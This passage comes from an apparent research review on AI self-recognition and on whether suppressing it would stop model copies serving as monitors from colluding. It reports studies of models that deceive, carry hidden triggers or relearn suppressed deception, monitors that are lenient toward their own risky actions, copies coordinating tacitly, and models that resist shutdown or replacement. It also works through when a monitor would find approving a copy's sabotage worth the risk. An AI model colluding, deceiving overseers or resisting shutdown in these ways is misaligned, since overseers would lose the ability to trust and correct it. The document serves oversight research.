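The result was starker for GPT-4o models trained on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code. They gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, even the model whose mixture contained only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards suppressed misalignment much better, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned with that prompt, several times the rate without it.

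The added instruction could itself become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later prompts left out the instruction, most of these models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When prompts included the instruction, the models trained with it gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also led them to answer as Hitler in a substantial share of cases.

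These experiments suppressed misbehavior, so they are only an analogy for self-recognition. Nobody seems to have looked for triggers in a model trained not to recognize its own text. But identity-confusion training used pairs of news summaries, so a model could learn to guess only on questions like those. A developer would want to test the model on code, long conversations and text that appears as its own earlier turn.

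### Reading authorship from activations

A probe can test for an authorship signal without asking the model whether it wrote the text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, four small open models summarized 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences. The researchers fed each model its own summaries and the human summaries of the same articles, and averaged the activity in one layer over all the words in each summary. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the summaries and tested it on the rest.

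Its AUC was at least 98.6% for every model, even when the model saw the summary without the article. Perplexity scored 32% to 52% under the same conditions. Formatting and length explain little of this, because accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers removed capital letters and punctuation and kept only pairs of nearly equal length.

But the classifier may be detecting machine writing in general. The researchers also tested the classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activity with summaries by Ministral 3 8B, a model from another developer. It separated these from human summaries with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for Llama's own. If the test contained equal numbers of human and Ministral summaries, the classifier must have put at least 97% of Ministral's in the same category as Llama's. The classifier trained on Ministral's activity was more selective,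 but by the same reasoning it put more than half of the Llama models' summaries in the same category as Ministral's. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses classifiers of this kind to detect machine writing in general.

Comparing a model's text with other models' text is a fairer test. Zhou and colleagues did this with the final-layer activity h that a model produces as it reads a single text and the question about its author. From 400 texts of each kind, they found the main directions in the activity for the model's own text (V_own) and for the other source's text (V_other). They then compared

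E_own = ‖V_ownᵀh‖ and E_other = ‖V_otherᵀh‖,

and assigned the text to whichever source gave the larger value. With this calculation guiding its answers, Qwen3 8B was right 99.5% of the time when the other texts were by people and 94.3% when they were by ChatGPT, but only 65.7% when they were by Llama 3.1 8B. So a signal that separates Qwen's text from another model's does exist, but it can be much weaker than the one that separates it from human text. The activity also differed between human and ChatGPT text, neither of which was Qwen's own, so a difference between two sources needn't mean that the model represents one of them as itself.

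There is a deeper problem with asking a probe to find nothing, which is that much of the signal is in the words. Laubrock compared probes with simpler classifiers, reporting results as a sensitivity score, d′. It converts to an AUC as follows:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

On the short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, or an AUC of 0.83. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.89, and a probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, reached 0.85. Any capable language model would therefore show some difference in activity between such texts. Better questions are whether suppression weakens the signal, and whether the remaining signal is stronger than in an unrelated model given the same texts.

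The models often failed to use this information in their answers. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B ranked AI messages as more AI-like than human ones only 28% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A habit of answering "human" wouldn't affect the ranking, so the model must have been treating real signs of AI writing as signs of human writing, and vice versa.

Laubrock's pilot work shows a similar gap in larger models judging their own messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 14% of its own messages as AI-written. But when it judged messages by itself, GPT-5.4 and students, its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Opus would seem almost unable to recognize its own messages as AI-written if it were judged only by its answers.

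To find where post-training had changed the answers, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of each of two models. From about the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the question and answer prompt that followed the text carried the change over, but swapping them at the text itself did not. Post-training therefore seems to have changed mainly how these models use what they have read.

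Further training had a similar effect. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts. The model had to judge whether a person or an AI had written each text, not whether it had written the text itself. After training, its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages, while the results of probes on the text itself changed little. If identity-confusion training works the same way, it would disrupt the model's answers without removing the underlying signal.

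### Readable but unused

A signal that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does. *LLM Self-Recognition* created such a signal on purpose by steering the model that wrote the text. At every word, it added a random vector to the activity in a middle layer. The vector was 99.7% zeros, so in Llama 3.1 8B it changed only about 12 of 4,096 numbers. The paper steered two copies of the model with different vectors and gave the finished texts to an unsteered copy to read.

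The reader's activity showed which copy had written a text. A small neural network trained on that activity was right 99.1% of the time, and 89.3% after a paraphrasing program had rewritten the texts. Checking which vector the activity resembled more was right 84.6% of the time and required no training. The vectors were random, so there is no particular reason to think the reader would judge the texts differently because of them. Steering the writer could therefore also put a readable signature into text for a reader that had lost every natural cue, though this worked poorly across model families.

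Signals that arise naturally in a model can also have little effect on it. G. and Lindsey found that Llama's activity tracked its uncertainty about the next word, but steering the activity along that pattern barely changed the uncertainty. Steering along a similar pattern for surprise at the previous word did change it. Both patterns were easy to read from the activity, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

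A probe can also miss something that matters. G. found no single direction whose activity correlated above about 0.6 with Llama's claims of authorship, even though steering along one direction controlled those claims almost completely. In Laubrock's study, probes trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages in the wrong order for several models. So after a developer deletes one authorship direction, something else may still carry the information. Projecting Ackerman and Panickssery's vector out of a text, for example, changed Llama's answers very little.

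### Confidence as a test that asks nothing

If a model's behavior still depends on who wrote a text when nobody mentions authorship, suppression has not removed everything. The most basic behavior to test is how confidently it predicts the next word, which G. and Lindsey measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum covers every possible next word or word fragment. If two words are equally likely, H is 0.69, and if one word is certain, H is 0. When models of about 70 billion weights read answers to the same prompts, H was 0.1 to 0.4 lower on their own answers than on other models'.

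They traced this gap through the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers have released versions from every stage. The model went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They showed each version its own answers and those of five other models, either in an assistant message, in a user message, or without chat formatting.

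| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Text in an assistant message | Text in a user message or without formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Almost no gap | Almost no gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | More confident on its own text | Less confident on its own text |
| After preference optimization | More confident on its own text | More confident on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Larger gap | Larger gap, with the biggest increase |

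Supervised fine-tuning therefore produced a signal that depended on the message's label, and preference optimization extended it to text in other places. This matters for judges and monitors because they usually read a copy's work in a user message. However, OLMo's own answers also changed at every stage, so some of the gap may have appeared because its answers became more predictable to any reader. G. and Lindsey ruled out this explanation in their comparison of five finished chat models, but they don't report the same check for the stages of OLMo.

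The signal also persists when the models play a character. When all five wrote and read as pirates, or as scientists, each was still most confident on its own text. By contrast, when asked, Llama's assistant almost always denied writing the pirate's summaries. Confidence and explicit answers can therefore suggest opposite conclusions about whether a model has the ability, and G. and Lindsey's experiments with planted openings suggest that the two depend on different mechanisms.

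For that reason, training on authorship questions might not touch the confidence gap. Removing it could also be undesirable, because part of it seems to come from something useful. G. and Lindsey added one word at a time to a text and compared the model's entropy before (H) and after (H′) the word. If the model gave the word probability p, its surprise is S = −ln p, and the results roughly fit

(H′ − H)/H = a(S − H)/H + b.

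When a word is less surprising than expected, the model becomes less uncertain about what follows. The slope of this relationship, a, was similar in the base and chat versions of Llama. The constant, b, was near zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chat formatting, where the model became more certain even after a word exactly as surprising as expected. A text full of words the model would have chosen itself should therefore make it steadily more confident. Training away this effect might make the model less confident while writing, a serious drawback for a monitor that only needs to be impartial.

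A more practical standard would require a judge's scores and a monitor's approvals to stop depending on authorship. Researchers would still have to test this separately from the model's answers about authorship, as Qwen's behavior in Li and colleagues' guessing game showed.

### How quickly removed abilities come back

Retraining is the standard test in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or skills from a trained model. If a few steps of fine-tuning restore a skill, the model probably still had most of what the skill requires. None of the unlearning studies below concerns self-recognition, so they are only analogies.

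In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model would have appeared to know no Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

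They also trained a new network with random weights to copy the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its weights. Models suppressed with ordinary unlearning methods also relearned quickly, while new networks trained to copy them learned much more slowly. One of these methods trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next words, much as identity-confusion training pushes a model toward an even split between two summaries.

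Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by having it copy its undamaged self. The damaged weights are

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN,

where w is the original weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the original to replace, and β scales the noise. More damage cost more repair and gave more resistance. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

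Self-recognition is more like a habit than a body of knowledge, so the nearest comparison is a study of deception. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. When a system prompt told the models to please the user, they often affirmed a false belief although they knew the right answer. Training them to answer as they would without that pressure cut the share of flagged answers from 71.1% to 1.1% in QwQ and from 63.1% to 4.9% in a DeepSeek model. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers then raised it to 65.2% and 82.5%, respectively.

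Those figures need a comparison, since ten steps might also teach deception to a model that had never been deceptive. Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions on which they had not given in to the user. After the examples, QwQ gave in on 44% of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31%, so relearning deception was easier than learning it for the first time. Probes suggested that the models still detected the pressure in the prompt and that the training had mainly added a correction in the late layers, which may explain the difference. Ordinary further training did not undo the removal. After 100 steps on honest answers, the rates were still only 2.2% and 5.8%.

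Tang and Khanna made the removal last longer by simulating the retraining attack during unlearning. Ten deceptive examples then raised the rate to only 4.0% and 10.7%, but on QwQ the protection failed after 25 examples. Unlearning had also taught the models to ignore the system prompt in general, and the protection made this worse. Even without it, they kept only 2 of 30 secrets that the prompt asked them to keep, down from 27 and 28. A second method, which trained the models to acknowledge the pressure and answer honestly anyway, preserved their ability to keep secrets but was no more resistant to retraining. A monitor trained to disregard authorship might similarly disregard other context it needs.

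Other suppression methods vary in how well they withstand retraining. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, training on ten unrelated examples is enough to restore most of the dangerous abilities suppressed by RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports a more durable method based on projecting the model's internal activity. Most of the methods it compares cut accuracy on the targeted material to below 0.4 (guessing gives 0.35), but one pass of retraining on similar material raised it above 0.45. With the projection method, accuracy stayed below 0.4 after five passes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method that also slowed relearning, by targeting the less prominent components of a model's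 activity.

A model may appear to resist retraining only because the retraining was too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model could seem robust when the retraining data left out the forgotten material, then recover most of that material when the data included it. With one training algorithm, no model recovered anything, regardless of unlearning method, so this attack could not show which method was better.

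Fast relearning alone would be weak evidence that suppression only hid self-recognition, because models can learn to recognize their own text from about a hundred samples even when nobody has suppressed anything. Researchers would need to give the same samples to a suppressed model and to one that never had the ability, such as the base version, and see which improves faster on texts it has not seen.

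Training a fresh network to copy the suppressed model may work less well for self-recognition than it did for Korean. The new network would learn to write by imitating a chat model's output, and in OLMo, supervised fine-tuning on text the model had not written was enough to produce a confidence gap. The new network might therefore develop its own version of this signal as it learned to write.

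## Would removing self-recognition stop copies from colluding?

Removing self-recognition would probably reduce some of the favoritism between copies of a model, but a monitor could still go easy on a copy for other reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would stop deliberate collusion. The case for using it as a defense has four premises:

1. Copies can collude only if each knows that the other is a copy.
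2. They learn this by recognizing each other's text.
3. Developers can remove that ability, and it stays removed.
4. Removing it does more good than harm.

If collusion includes any failure that comes from an interaction between copies, then copies can collude without recognizing each other. For example, a monitor that shares a copy's mistaken belief will approve the copy's bad work even if it can't identify the author.

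Deliberate collusion seems to require some knowledge of the other party, but that knowledge can't all come from text. An agent usually writes its code before the monitor has written anything, so it can't recognize the monitor from its text. It must be told, or guess, that a copy will review its work. In that case, removing self-recognition would affect only what the monitor knows.

### Disguising the author

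To test the effect of reducing a monitor's self-recognition, Mahbub and Feng edited answers so that a judge would find it harder to tell which was its own. This method, called authorship obfuscation, doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it also works on commercial models.

The researchers used the answers from their multiple-choice experiment, in which five models judged pairs of answers, exactly one of them correct. The questions were about stories and magazine articles from the QuALITY dataset, which average about 4,200 words. Each answer was one of four options with a short reason. The researchers dropped pairs where the order of the answers changed the verdict. A case is harmful if the judge's own answer was wrong.

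The stronger judges were more accurate overall but were worse at judging their own mistakes. DeepSeek V3 judged its own answers better than other models' 73% of the time, when they were actually better 66% of the time. It outperformed two Llama 4 models overall but did worse than both on the harmful cases.

The researchers then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The five judges became worse at identifying their own answers and chose the rival's correct answer more often. Four additional judges showed the same pattern. In the table, the recognition figures cover all pairs, and the other figures cover only harmful cases.

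| Judge | Identifies its own answer, before | After | Chooses the correct rival answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

These improvements are small. Kimi K2 chose its own wrong answer in about 71% of harmful cases before the edit and 68% after. For the four judges, the edit eliminated 4% to 9% of the harmful choices.

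Mistral's results are hard to explain by self-recognition. It almost never picked out its own answer when asked, yet it preferred that answer in 73% of the harmful cases, and the edit helped it the most. It may simply have judged its wrong answers to be correct.

Replacing words could also lower the quality of an answer, which would make any judge like it less. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. These judges' preferences changed much less. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 edited answers with the originals, five people per pair, and found no difference in quality.

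Those checks make lower quality an unlikely explanation, but they don't separate recognition from familiarity, because a synonym the judge would not have chosen also makes the judge's own answer less predictable to it.

The edit also affected correct answers. Across all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was right, six of the nine judges became more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, 5.4%, while DeepSeek V3 lost 2.8%. Mistral lost 0.3% overall even though it improved on the harmful cases, so it presumably rejected more of its own correct answers.

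On code, recognition and preference sometimes changed independently. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model rewrite the judge's programs in a different style and confirmed that they still gave the same outputs. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5, the rewriting raised its accuracy from 23% to 55%, but it still recognized its own programs only about 14% of the time. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its programs against Mistral 7B's, its recognition rose from 33% to 56% after the rewriting, and its accuracy didn't change. Neither result is precise, because judging from the percentages, the GPT-3.5 comparison probably included only about 22 programs and the other included fewer. Still, the results give little reason to think that preference falls because recognition does.

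A more thorough edit can bring recognition of code down to chance. In *Style, Not Self*, five commercial models solved 257 short programming problems, then tried to pick their own solution from a pair. They mostly picked the longer solution, and their accuracy against a given opponent correlated at 0.93 with how often their own solution was longer. The researchers then removed comments, explanatory text and type labels, gave the variables neutral names and standardized the formatting. The edited programs passed the tests as often as before, but ten of the twelve results the researchers rechecked were indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for its own code also disappeared.

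A classifier trained on the edited programs could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so the edit had removed the cues that the models were using but left others that a model could learn to use. Stripping comments also takes information away from a monitor, since a comment may reveal what a piece of code is for.

### Shared belief

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This increased both recognition and harmful self-preference. If judges recognize their own answers by style, the paraphrasing should have reduced both more than replacing two words.

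The judge could apparently still use the content. Suppose it had chosen option A and the rival had chosen option B. After the paraphrase, both answers sound like the judge, but only its own supports option A. This agreement, which Mahbub and Feng call shared belief, can then determine both which answer the judge claims as its own and which it prefers.

The paraphrase may also have weakened the argument, because the judge was rewriting one it disagreed with. Mahbub and Feng describe quality checks only for the synonym edits. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would be a fairer test, because both would then go through the same process.

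To compare the influence of style and belief, Mahbub and Feng had the judge and its rival explain each other's answers. The judge's original answer was wrong and the rival's was correct. The judge then had to choose between the rival's answer, explained in the judge's words, and its own, explained in the rival's words.

The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when the explanation for it was their own. The two weaker judges became less accurate, because the rival's explanation tended to reinforce their original mistake. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong judges prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their earlier choice. But strong models also write better explanations, and a good explanation of the correct option should persuade any judge. The weaker judges' results are also consistent with this account, since their rivals were often stronger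 models that could make a wrong option sound convincing.

No method of hiding authorship can completely remove the effect of shared beliefs, because a judge has to use its own beliefs about what is correct. Monitors have the same problem. A model that wrongly believes a command deletes only temporary files may run the command as an agent and approve it as a monitor. This can happen even if both copies are trying to do their jobs and neither knows that the other exists.

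*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in models grading multiple-choice answers. The researchers used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. A judge grading this way cannot recognize anyone's style, because it compares only the chosen options.

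### Leniency toward one's own actions

Khullar and colleagues found that monitors' leniency depends heavily on where an action appears in the conversation. They compared a monitor that read a proposed action in a new conversation with one that rated the action after taking it. In one experiment, models fixed bugs in real software and rated their own fixes from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran tests to see which fixes worked.

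When the model rated fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for failing fixes. When another model wrote the fixes, the AUC was 0.99 in both arrangements, so a developer who tested the monitor only on other models' work could miss the problem.

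In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving the monitor more room to reason didn't consistently help. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports similar leniency across ten models. After being forced to click a phishing link, models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

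Khullar and colleagues think that models recognize their own actions in some way, because the leniency is usually strongest toward actions the model generated itself. But recognizing the text can't be enough to cause the leniency, because the same model judged the same fixes accurately in a new conversation. Recognition isn't always necessary either, since in the tests of phishing emails and other computer tasks, the researchers supplied the actions, and placing them in the model's own turn still lowered some risk ratings.

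Fixing this is also much simpler than retraining the model. A developer can copy the transcript and the proposed action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. A copy acting as a separate monitor usually rates actions in a separate conversation already, so this kind of leniency is mainly a problem when one model checks itself partway through a task.

### Knowing or guessing that the other is a copy

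A model doesn't have to recognize its own text if something else in the conversation identifies the author. Author labels alone can change the scores that judges give, and file names or a developer's instructions could supply the same information. A model might also guess correctly that a copy of itself wrote the text, because developers often use one model for several roles.

Even then, knowing that the other party is a copy doesn't reliably make models cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. The researchers told some models that they were playing against themselves and others that they were playing against another AI agent. This changed contributions in five or six of nine pairs of instructions. In one version of the game, most models contributed less with a supposed copy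 than with another agent when told to serve the group, and more when told to be selfish. The game didn't involve reviewing another player's work, so it provides little evidence of how a monitor would treat a copy's sabotage.

Copies can also end up coordinating because they make similar choices. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for a choice that stands out to everyone, such as a landmark where two people might look for each other if they had not agreed on a meeting place. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered five times of the week, including Saturday night. Some instructions were to match another player's choice, and others were only to pick an option.

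The researchers measured how often two randomly chosen players would agree. If n players choose among m options and mⱼ of them choose option j, the score is

m × Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If six of ten players choose one of five options and the other four all choose another, two players picked at random would agree with probability (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.47. Multiplying by 5, the number of options, gives a score of 2.33. Random choices give a score of about 1.

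| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more often when they were trying to, whereas the models agreed nearly as often without trying. This suggests that similar models coordinate largely because they have similar tendencies. Each column of models includes closely related models as well as exact copies, and Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinated better than a mixture of families. More reasoning didn't improve coordination, and sometimes led a model to choose the first option in a shuffled list.

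Two copies with the same habits might therefore settle on the same signal without arranging it in advance. A monitor trained to ignore authorship could still notice the signal. But with five options, a score of 2 means that two players match only 40% of the time, so relying on such matches to hide sabotage would be risky. These questions also gave the models nothing to hide and no reason to deceive anyone.

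### Traits passed on through training

A model might also become lenient by learning from a relative's output. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, though later work found transfer between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

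If leniency can spread this way, a biased judge could pass it to related models through data that looks harmless, even if those models could not recognize the judge's style or identify the source of the data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's original trait could miss the change.

But the effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared in the open models they tested when training adjusted all the weights instead of learning a small LoRA correction. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt changed. One Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in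 training but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. These experiments tested favorite animals and similar preferences, so they are weak evidence about whether a monitor would learn to ignore dangerous actions.

### Whom a model treats as itself

Recognizing a copy's text can lead a model to collude only if the model also tends to treat copies differently from other models. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Separate versions learned to identify with their weights, their goal, their preferences, their model family or the particular running process. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values.

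The researchers then told each model that an identical deployment existed elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Before the training, the models answered yes less than 1% of the time. After it, the versions that identified with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, those that identified with their goal 80%, and those that identified with their preferences 83%. The versions that identified with the running process never answered yes.

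The training also changed how the models treated copies. The researchers proposed shutting a model down and giving its work to a replacement. Before training, the models accepted an identical replacement 47% of the time and an unrelated one 58% of the time, so they did not favor copies. After learning to identify with their weights, they accepted the identical replacement 74% of the time and the unrelated one 18%.

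A few statements about identity were therefore enough to create a preference for copies, and the information about the copy came from the prompt, not from the copy's writing. If a similar preference affected monitoring, suppressing text recognition wouldn't remove it. But Hao and Ho used hypothetical choices and didn't ask the models to review a copy's work.

Training a model to identify only with the running process could weaken one reason for collusion, since the model would regard its copies as strangers. But that training also made the models 52 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to end the process, so it could make a model harder to shut down.

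### What suppression could gain

Suppressing self-recognition would still remove what may be the easiest way for copies to collude. If a monitor recognizes a copy by its ordinary style, the copy doesn't have to add a signal or arrange anything in advance, and an investigator would find nothing unusual in the text. The other ways to collude require a label, a lucky guess, a shared mistake or a bias acquired in training.

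Suppression could also make deliberate collusion riskier for the monitor. Suppose a monitor wants to protect its copies and gains G from approving a copy's sabotage but loses L from approving anyone else's. If it thinks there is a probability q that a copy wrote the work, approval pays only when

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(G + L).

If L is three times G, the monitor has to be more than 75% sure that a copy wrote the work for approval to be worth the risk. Suppose copies write half of the work, and the monitor correctly classifies 80% of their work and 80% of other work. When it recognizes a piece of work as a copy's, it is right 80% of the time, so approval is worth the risk. Without recognition, it can be only 50% sure, which is below the threshold.

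This example assumes that the monitor sees work by several authors. If copies write everything, q is 1 whether or not the monitor can recognize their style, so suppressing recognition doesn't help. Suppression would be more useful if the developer also mixed in other models' work and removed labels that identify the author. Even then, a monitor with less to lose might take the risk.

Suppressing self-recognition could also reduce ordinary bias. Training models to recognize their own text usually increased their preference for it, and hiding authorship reduced harmful self-preference a little. Even a small reduction could help a benchmark or training process that uses the same judge thousands of times.

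The drawbacks depend on the method. Identity-confusion training worsened misbehavior in models that also went through bad training, and fine-tuning probably leaves traces of authorship in the model that could let self-recognition return. Editing the text avoids both problems because the model doesn't change, but the developer has to edit every item, and the edits may remove evidence that the monitor needs. Suppressing self-recognition inside the model also removes a possible defense against attacks that insert text as though the model had written it.

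### Using a judge from another family

A developer can avoid self-recognition by having a different model review the work. Mahbub and Feng recommend this, and it also reduces favoritism toward close relatives. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from a relative of the judge.

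Comparing how a Qwen judge treats Qwen answers with how it treats Llama answers would mix favoritism with quality, because the Qwen answers may be better. The researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers:

family preference = (support from the family's own judge) − (average support from the other three judges).

Support is how often a judge prefers an answer, with half credit if changing the order of the answers reverses the verdict. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The differences for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

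Much of this favoritism seems to come from familiar wording. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated effect of the judge belonging to the same family as the model that wrote the answer fell by 61%. A judge from another family would usually find the text less familiar, so using one addresses a cause of favoritism that suppressing recognition may not remove.

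It doesn't guarantee independent mistakes, though. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known better choices. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

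effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three, it is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Across the six leading models in the study, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Some of these shared errors may come from wrong reference answers, which make correct judges appear to make the same mistake. This matters more when judges are right over 90% of the time. But wrong reference answers wouldn't explain why the Gemini judges' errors were no more alike than those of judges from different developers.

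The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open model was only 0.07. Adding five open models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Weaker judges can be independent because they make different mistakes, but they may also make many more.

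If a capable enough model from another family is available, using it as the monitor still looks like a better first choice than suppressing self-recognition. It removes exact self-recognition without depending on whether fine-tuning erased the ability, and it reduces the bias toward familiar wording. If the developer has no suitable outside model, or can't send confidential work to one, hiding authorship may be a useful second choice. A developer can also do both.

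### Testing deliberate collusion

The experiments on judges measure favoritism, not a plan to deceive the developer. Mahbub and Feng's judges had nothing to gain by choosing their own wrong answers. St. Amand and colleagues warn that a monitor might recognize a copy of itself and collude with it outright, but they didn't test for that. Khullar and colleagues note that ruling out scheming would not rule out the leniency they found.

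Removing the favoritism might not affect a scheming monitor, because it could already be judging ordinary work fairly. A monitor that favors familiar code could also still report clear sabotage every time.

Some evidence suggests that trained recognition can support deliberate collusion. *Style, Not Self* cites a study in which a monitor trained to recognize its partner's code colluded effectively even after the comments were removed. This result does not show whether suppressing recognition would prevent collusion.

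A direct test would need a monitor with a reason to protect its copies. Researchers could suppress recognition in one version of the monitor and leave it intact in another, then have both review sabotage by copies and by other models, with the author sometimes named and sometimes hidden. If suppression made the monitor report more of its copies' sabotage only when the author was hidden, then recognition would be one way for the monitor to collude, but a label naming the author would work in its place. If suppression made no difference whether the author was named or hidden, the monitor would probably be relying on something else. The researchers would also have to check that the suppressed monitor could still detect sabotage by other models, and that it had not become more suspicious of everything, which would also lead it to report more of its copies.
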